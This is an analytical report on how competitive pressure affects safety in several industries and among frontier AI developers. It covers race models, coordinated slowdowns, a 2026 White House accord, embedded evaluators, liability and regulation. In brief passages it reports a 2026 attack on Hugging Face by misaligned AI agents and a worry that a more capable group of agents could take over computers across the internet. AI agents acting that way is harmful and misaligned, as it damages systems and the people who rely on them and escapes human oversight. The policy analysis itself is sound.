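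BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which profits differed from the airline's goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This complicates Rose's finding, because she looked for a steady fall in accidents as profits rose. Perhaps managers take the most risks when saving a little more could still get them to the target, like the runner who is slightly behind in Stafford and colleagues' comparison.

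However, attention from financial markets doesn't always make companies less careful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers talk about safety more often when they present results. Analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers, but analysts also ask them difficult questions.

### When business is good

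*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a boom makes companies safer, as it would if shortage of money were the only problem. It studied American metal mines, where the price of the product depends on world markets rather than on any one mine's behavior, and combined three decades of prices for 16 metals with each mine's quarterly injury reports.

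When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. Government inspectors also found more safety violations, including more that they attributed to negligence or wilful disregard. A high price makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping for training or repairs costs more.

Many mining companies own several mines and move money between them. If the price of copper rises, a company's silver mine may have more money to spend even though silver is worth no more than before. Charles and colleagues found that injuries fell at mines in that position. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, however, the temptation to produce more outweighed the safety benefit of the extra money. The main uncertainty is how much money parent companies passed on, which Charles and colleagues inferred from the price changes.

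An AI developer with a popular model resembles a mine whose metal has risen in price. It may have plenty of cash for safety work, but each week of delay costs it more revenue than it did when few people wanted the product. Raising more money would do little for a developer that is reluctant to wait, though it would help one that can't afford to test.

### Customers who want leniency

Competition for customers is most clearly harmful when customers want less care. A 2013 study by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel used records of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state capped the price of a test, so garages had little room to compete by charging more for a better one. Drivers mainly wanted to pass, and could go to another garage next time if theirs was strict.

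Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars on emissions tests. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which may explain their leniency. The study was observational, so areas with many garages may differ from others in ways the records don't capture. But drivers gained from a false pass while everyone who breathed the air bore the harm, so competition gave the garages little reason to protect the public.

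AI companies that pay outsiders to test their models could create the same problem if they were free to choose the most lenient tester. A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid unfavorable reports, even if nobody asks it to change one.

### Where competition makes products safer

Fierce competition did not make flying in the United States more dangerous. Before 1978 the government controlled fares and routes, so airlines competed mainly on service. Rose describes the fear that the industry's good safety record might have depended on those controls. After the government removed them, new airlines entered and fares fell, but Rose's accident data show no rise in risk.

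Ian Savage, a transport economist, writes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. In theory, they should offer different levels of safety at different prices, but market failures lead the mainstream airlines to offer much the same level. The government kept inspecting aircraft after it stopped setting fares, and an airline that has a crash can face worse insurance terms and a damaged reputation, as well as losing the plane.

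English hospitals are a better comparison because the rules of competition changed while the work stayed much the same. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which could bargain over prices but had little information about how many patients died. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that death rates after heart attacks were higher where hospitals had more competitors. Waiting times, which the authorities could see, got shorter.

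From 2006, patients could choose between hospitals, the government fixed prices, and more information about quality was public. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates now fell more in areas with more competition. Critics point out that people having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital, so competition could have saved them only by improving hospitals in general. If the two findings are right, hospitals competed on what their customers could see and had reason to value, which did not include survival in the first period.

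Car makers also respond selectively to pressure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars did acceptably well. Manufacturers redesigned their cars because buyers and journalists follow the ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

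Competition over these ratings protects people inside the car much more than it protects pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. The institute has found that tall vehicles with high bonnets are about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping fronts, yet the tall vehicles have sold very well.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether competition leads companies to cut safety depends on the sector and its regulation, so each sector needs its own remedy. They contrast self-driving cars, whose crashes are easy to see and to trace to one company, with social media, where the harm that recommendation algorithms do to users is hard to measure. In October 2023, a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General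 Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept expanding.

This is a good argument against treating every competition in AI as a race to the bottom. It is less reassuring about frontier models, because one developer's decision affects many sectors at once. A hospital's regulator can reject an unreliable diagnostic tool, but it can't control whether the underlying model helps someone break into a power company's computers.

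### Which results carry over to AI

None of these industries matches frontier AI in every respect that seems to matter. The table is rough because each industry includes easier and harder cases.

| Field | Can buyers judge safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | When does a failure show? | Can a regulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New drugs** | Hardly | Patients | Often after years | Yes, before sale |
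| **Airlines** | Hardly | Passengers and crew | At once | Yes, by grounding aircraft |
| **Emissions tests** | They may prefer leniency | The public | Seldom traced | Yes, by withdrawing a licence |
| **New cars** | Partly, from crash ratings | Occupants and other road users | In a crash | Yes, usually after sale |
| **Frontier AI** | Reliability, but rarely protection of outsiders | Users and the public | From minutes to years | In the US, review before release is voluntary |

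Buyers of AI soon notice a model's mistakes in their own work, but they cannot easily tell how thoroughly its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. As with hospitals and cars, competition will probably do little to improve what buyers can't see, unless someone publishes results that buyers can compare and care about.

When AI harms outsiders, even perfectly informed customers may not push developers toward safety, because they may prefer a model with fewer safeguards. Emissions testing is the nearest comparison in that case. Caskey and Ozel's results are more encouraging: pressure to meet a profit target did less damage where the law or a large customer made injuries expensive. Liability for harm to strangers could have the same effect on an AI developer, if a court could trace the harm to its model and the developer could pay.

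People can learn only from failures they notice, so it matters when failures appear. Some AI failures are visible at once, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Others could take years to appear, like the side effects of a drug, and by then the developer may have released several more models. A developer also can't always repair its mistakes the way protein scientists do, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

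Most of these studies also measure frequent, limited harm, while the greatest worry about AI is a rare disaster. Frequent harm can fall while the risk of disaster rises. In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw recall that investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. A later inquiry found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. Likewise, an AI developer under pressure could reduce everyday errors, which its customers notice, while neglecting a danger that has not yet caused harm.

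The effect sizes don't transfer directly to AI. Cohn and Wardlaw, Caskey and Ozel, and Rose all measured what happens when pressure on a company rises or falls by an ordinary amount. A difference of 5% to 15% in accidents or injuries is weak evidence of how much safer the same companies would be with no pressure, or how they would behave when competing for a far larger prize.

A regulator with the power to stop a release may prevent pressure on a company from harming the public, as inspection possibly did at the largest airlines. But the drug study suggests that regulators can also be rushed. An agency that must judge a new AI model within 30 days, while the company and its customers wait, may approve some models because time has run out.

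## What reduces the pressure

An AI developer under competitive pressure hurries because being first brings rewards, because other people bear part of the harm, and because it can't tell whether its rivals are holding back. A remedy that changes none of these may still make AI safer, but it won't reduce the developer's reasons to hurry.

### A common rule for three developers

Gan's model separates the effect of the prize from the effect of the externality. It follows three developers through a critical period, which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe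 is 75%. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

When research is slower, developers learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability, but they also spend more months with systems that are already dangerous. Under Gan's main assumptions, the first effect is larger, so slower research makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose all three developers are at full speed and one of them considers finishing a month later.

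- It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because it has to wait longer for the money.
- It loses another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize.
- The industry's chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to about 25.7%, which adds 2.75% to the developer's expected payoff.

The gain just equals the loss, so the developer has no reason to slow down. Its delay would protect its two rivals' businesses as much as its own, but it doesn't count the benefit to them.

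If all three finish a month later, their chances of winning stay the same. Each loses only 0.25% from waiting, while the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to about 27%, a relative gain of 8.3%. All three therefore benefit from a rule that makes them wait, and extending the wait keeps benefiting them until the gain from another month falls to 0.25%. By then the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

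Gan also removes the two causes of haste separately. Without the contest, a lottery decides which developer wins the prize, regardless of speed. Without the externality, each developer counts the full danger that its research creates for all three. The first column of numbers below shows how much a month's delay by everyone must improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe before a developer is willing to wait. The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for finishing dates.

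| | Improvement needed | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No externality** | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

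Developers count only part of the danger and gain privately from speed, and these two causes of pressure multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large an improvement in safety to justify giving up any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Weakening either cause therefore weakens the effect of the other, so a remedy can do a lot of good by dealing with only one.

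### What depends on the inputs

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much the contest would have to matter for developers to race that fast, but doesn't measure how much it actually matters.

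If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Removing the contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after. The average is 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone would make developers go even faster. It also can't do so if the critical period is shorter than about 13 months. If developers learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

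The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Three developers who each choose their own speed go faster than they would choose to go together, as long as extra time makes AI safer and does so most when developers are moving fastest. The model's common rule is based only on the developers' joint interests. It leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe, which would justify a slower pace, and the benefits of getting better AI sooner, which would justify a faster one.

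No government is likely to hold capability research to 0.06% of computing power for almost six years. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. That is less than half of the full reduction, but more than one developer acting alone achieves by nearly stopping its research.

### Restraint by one developer and the race to the top

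If only one developer in Gan's model adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. By Gan's formulas, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its rivals might not slow down at all if the prize were smaller compared with the rest of their business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible promises to go slowly, but a company has little reason to make so large a sacrifice in either model.

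Amodei believes that one company can lead others to be more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", a developer adopts a careful practice and its rivals copy it because recruits, customers or journalists begin to expect it, so competition rewards some kinds of care. Rivals can also use safety techniques that the developer publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry.

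The order of events fits the idea that AI companies imitated one another's safety policies. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so imitation may explain only part of the change. Companies can also copy one another's loopholes. All three companies later made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

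A race to the top probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to see. If an outside review costs a company $20 million a year and attracts staff worth $50 million to it, rivals have good reason to commission reviews too. But the three-month delay in the earlier cash example cost the developer $15 billion, more than any plausible improvement in recruitment would repay.

The strategy also gives a developer a reason to stay ahead, as Amodei acknowledges. It could increase the danger overall if the practices it spreads take little effort and it speeds up development a lot, but nobody has measured either effect.

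### Calls to slow down together

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed in 2026, asks only for the option to slow down. It does not commit anyone to slowing down now, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse it.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

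People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little then. The models of that time couldn't deceive or attack anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

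Under his plan, each company first gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most capable models. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

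Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said in September that development should slow. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, a report for the Associated Press, list competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. They also report that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That spares its executives one deadline, though the company still needs investors' money.

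One criticism of these calls is that a slowdown benefits the companies that are ahead. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on some scale, a rival's score 80, and both gain two points a month. The rival will reach the leader's present level in 10 months. If a rule halves everyone's pace, the rival will need 20 months, so the leader can sell its current models for twice as long before the rival matches them. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but this is unlikely to reassure a company that is behind.

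A rule can avoid this effect by limiting only the most advanced models. In the same example, if the leader gains one point a month and the rival still gains two, the rival catches up after 20 months. The leader would then be giving up its advantage, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a rival close behind also adds to the pressure on the leader.

A slowdown is expensive for leading companies too. Anthropic, for example, has to pay its suppliers whether or not it has a new model to sell. A company's interest in a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good for everybody else, but it is a reason to look closely at who wrote the details.

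### Competition law

Developers who agree to slow down may break the law. American courts are suspicious of any agreement between competitors to limit what they sell, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

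Antitrust authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, together with Daimler, not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers who met to discuss the pace of research could make similar deals, such as agreeing that none of them would offer a costly safeguard.

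Sharing methods for testing models would carry much less legal risk for companies than agreeing to release nothing for six months. Gan notes that under American guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case. He would treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output. The two are hard to separate because limiting research also delays products.

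Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A statute is the simplest solution, because companies that obey it haven't made an agreement with each other. American law also lets competitors lobby together for such a statute.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company is to put four layers of checks in place:

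- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed

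The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord leaves legislation for later, saying only that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps".

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan points out that it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for what is in them. Each company also finds its own auditor, so a lenient auditor may get more business, like the lenient garages in New York.

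The four layers could still prevent accidents. Uber had no safety division before its fatal crash, and nobody on the Herald of Free Enterprise's route was responsible for seeing how separate decisions fitted together. A board committee that hears from everyone is more likely to notice how such decisions combine. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

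The accord does little to reduce the pressure, because being first is worth as much as before. Gan calculates that if every developer raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

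That calculation probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. In its model, they keep no computing power for customers, and this costs them nothing because the model ignores their current revenue. A company with Anthropic's bills could hardly stop serving customers. But even if developers didn't speed up at all, they would still have their original reasons to race.

The chemical industry has tried a similar approach. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let careless companies join to improve their reputations. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme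 did reduce accidents. The results may differ because an explosion damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. If so, the accord will do more to prevent failures that are expensive for developers than failures that mainly harm others.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation, with much the same access as an employee. Amodei wants such evaluators to check that companies follow their safety practices and keep their promises, and to report incidents. He also wants them to examine both the training process and the finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks.

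Anthropic has since given six METR staff access of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

People with this access can check facts that a company's published documents rarely establish, such as how many days the testers had, who set the deadline, whether customers received the version that passed the tests, and how much computing power a training run used. They could also check whether Anthropic really waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research. They can't easily verify what happens in projects they don't know about, or whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

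The pressure between rivals depends largely on how soon one company learns that another has sped up. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals facing a 12% yearly risk of disaster had about eight months to notice cheating, so evaluators who reported every three months would be quick enough.

Evaluators could do this without revealing trade secrets. A rival needs to know whether a company has stayed below an agreed limit, and a yes or no from an evaluator the rival trusts may be enough. There is currently no common limit to check. Anthropic also dropped METR's examination of how Anthropic divides computing power between capability and safety, which is close to what rivals would need to know.

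Bank supervision shows that outsiders can find a problem and still fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. Those supervisors had legal powers, which METR lacks. Evaluators who stay at a company for years may also come to see things as its staff do.

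### Liability

If courts make a developer pay for the harm its models do, it has more reason to be careful. The reward for being first stays the same, but the developer risks losing more money by hurrying. Evidence from other industries is encouraging for ordinary accidents. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings pressure and workplace injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more.

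Liability does least to deter the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and three more months of testing would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would save the public $100 billion on average, but it would save the company at most $15 billion in expected damages. The company will therefore skip the testing if the delay costs it $40 billion. If the disaster itself would destroy the business, victims would have nothing to collect, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make the company more cautious.

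The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an AI system did $10 million of damage, and a court found that there had been a one in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion of damage instead, the developer would pay the $10 million plus $1 billion for the risk it took. This would penalize recklessness while the developer still had money to pay.

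A court would have to estimate that small chance, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but here they would be a hundred times the compensation. Legislators could write a different rule, or require developers to carry insurance up to the amount that insurers can cover. Either would be more predictable than waiting for the first big case, which could take years to reach a verdict while developers release several more models.

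### Binding rules and their objections

A law can impose the same delay on every developer in a country. The potential reward may be as large as ever, but a company that waits doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals, because they have to wait too. If the law also has penalties, each company can be more confident that the others will comply.

Support for such laws grew during 2026, including among the companies they would bind. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on 2 June, the same week that two members of Congress, one from each party, put out a draft Great American AI Act (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants to discuss whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. The company didn't sign the White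 House accord, and it has interests on several sides because it both sells other developers' models and competes with them.

A testing requirement makes developers more careful without necessarily slowing the race. If companies know that a government test takes a month, they may rush the work beforehand to start the test sooner. A limit on the pace of research affects the race more directly, but the government has to define and measure that pace. Computing power is easier to measure than progress, but better methods let researchers achieve more with the same chips.

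Rules may also protect large companies from new competitors. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 25% of revenue for a company that takes in $200 million a year. Large companies are also more likely to be consulted when officials write the rules. Nolan reported that smaller developers were unhappy when the White House discussed its private testing framework with the biggest ones.

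Legislators can exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier. That keeps compliance cheap for newcomers, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested. But the leading companies know that, while they wait, exempt companies can catch up.

In Gan's model, keeping rivals out would reduce the pressure. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. The main objections to letting a few companies entrench themselves are therefore other harms, such as higher prices and the political power of whoever controls the technology. Those harms could be serious, and a government that wants fewer racers would do better to limit the race itself than to choose which companies win it.

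Publishing research openly would reduce market power. If every developer published its discoveries as soon as it made them, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold their best ideas, so they still gain by moving fast. Foreign rivals can also read their publications. The model covers only the risk of losing control of AI and leaves out the risk that people would use published methods to do harm.

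A national law doesn't bind developers abroad. If American developers are six months ahead and a law halves their pace while foreign developers continue at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months. In that time the Americans make progress that would otherwise have taken six months, so they gain six months for safety work. After that, foreign developers have caught up and the Americans face the same pressure as before. The lead could last longer if foreign developers rely heavily on copying the leaders, since there would be less to copy.

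Amodei wants to preserve the lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips to it, while also seeking an agreement on safety. The two aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. But without the restrictions, it might catch up before there was an agreement.

Governments have so far agreed on little that would limit how fast developers move. In summer 2026 the G7 leaders met AI executives in France, and the United Nations convened its 193 members in Geneva, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, were moving further apart. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks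 alone.

The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Prompt warnings could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. An agreement on the pace of AI development would also require each government to know what the other country's developers are training, and neither has yet agreed to let the other check.
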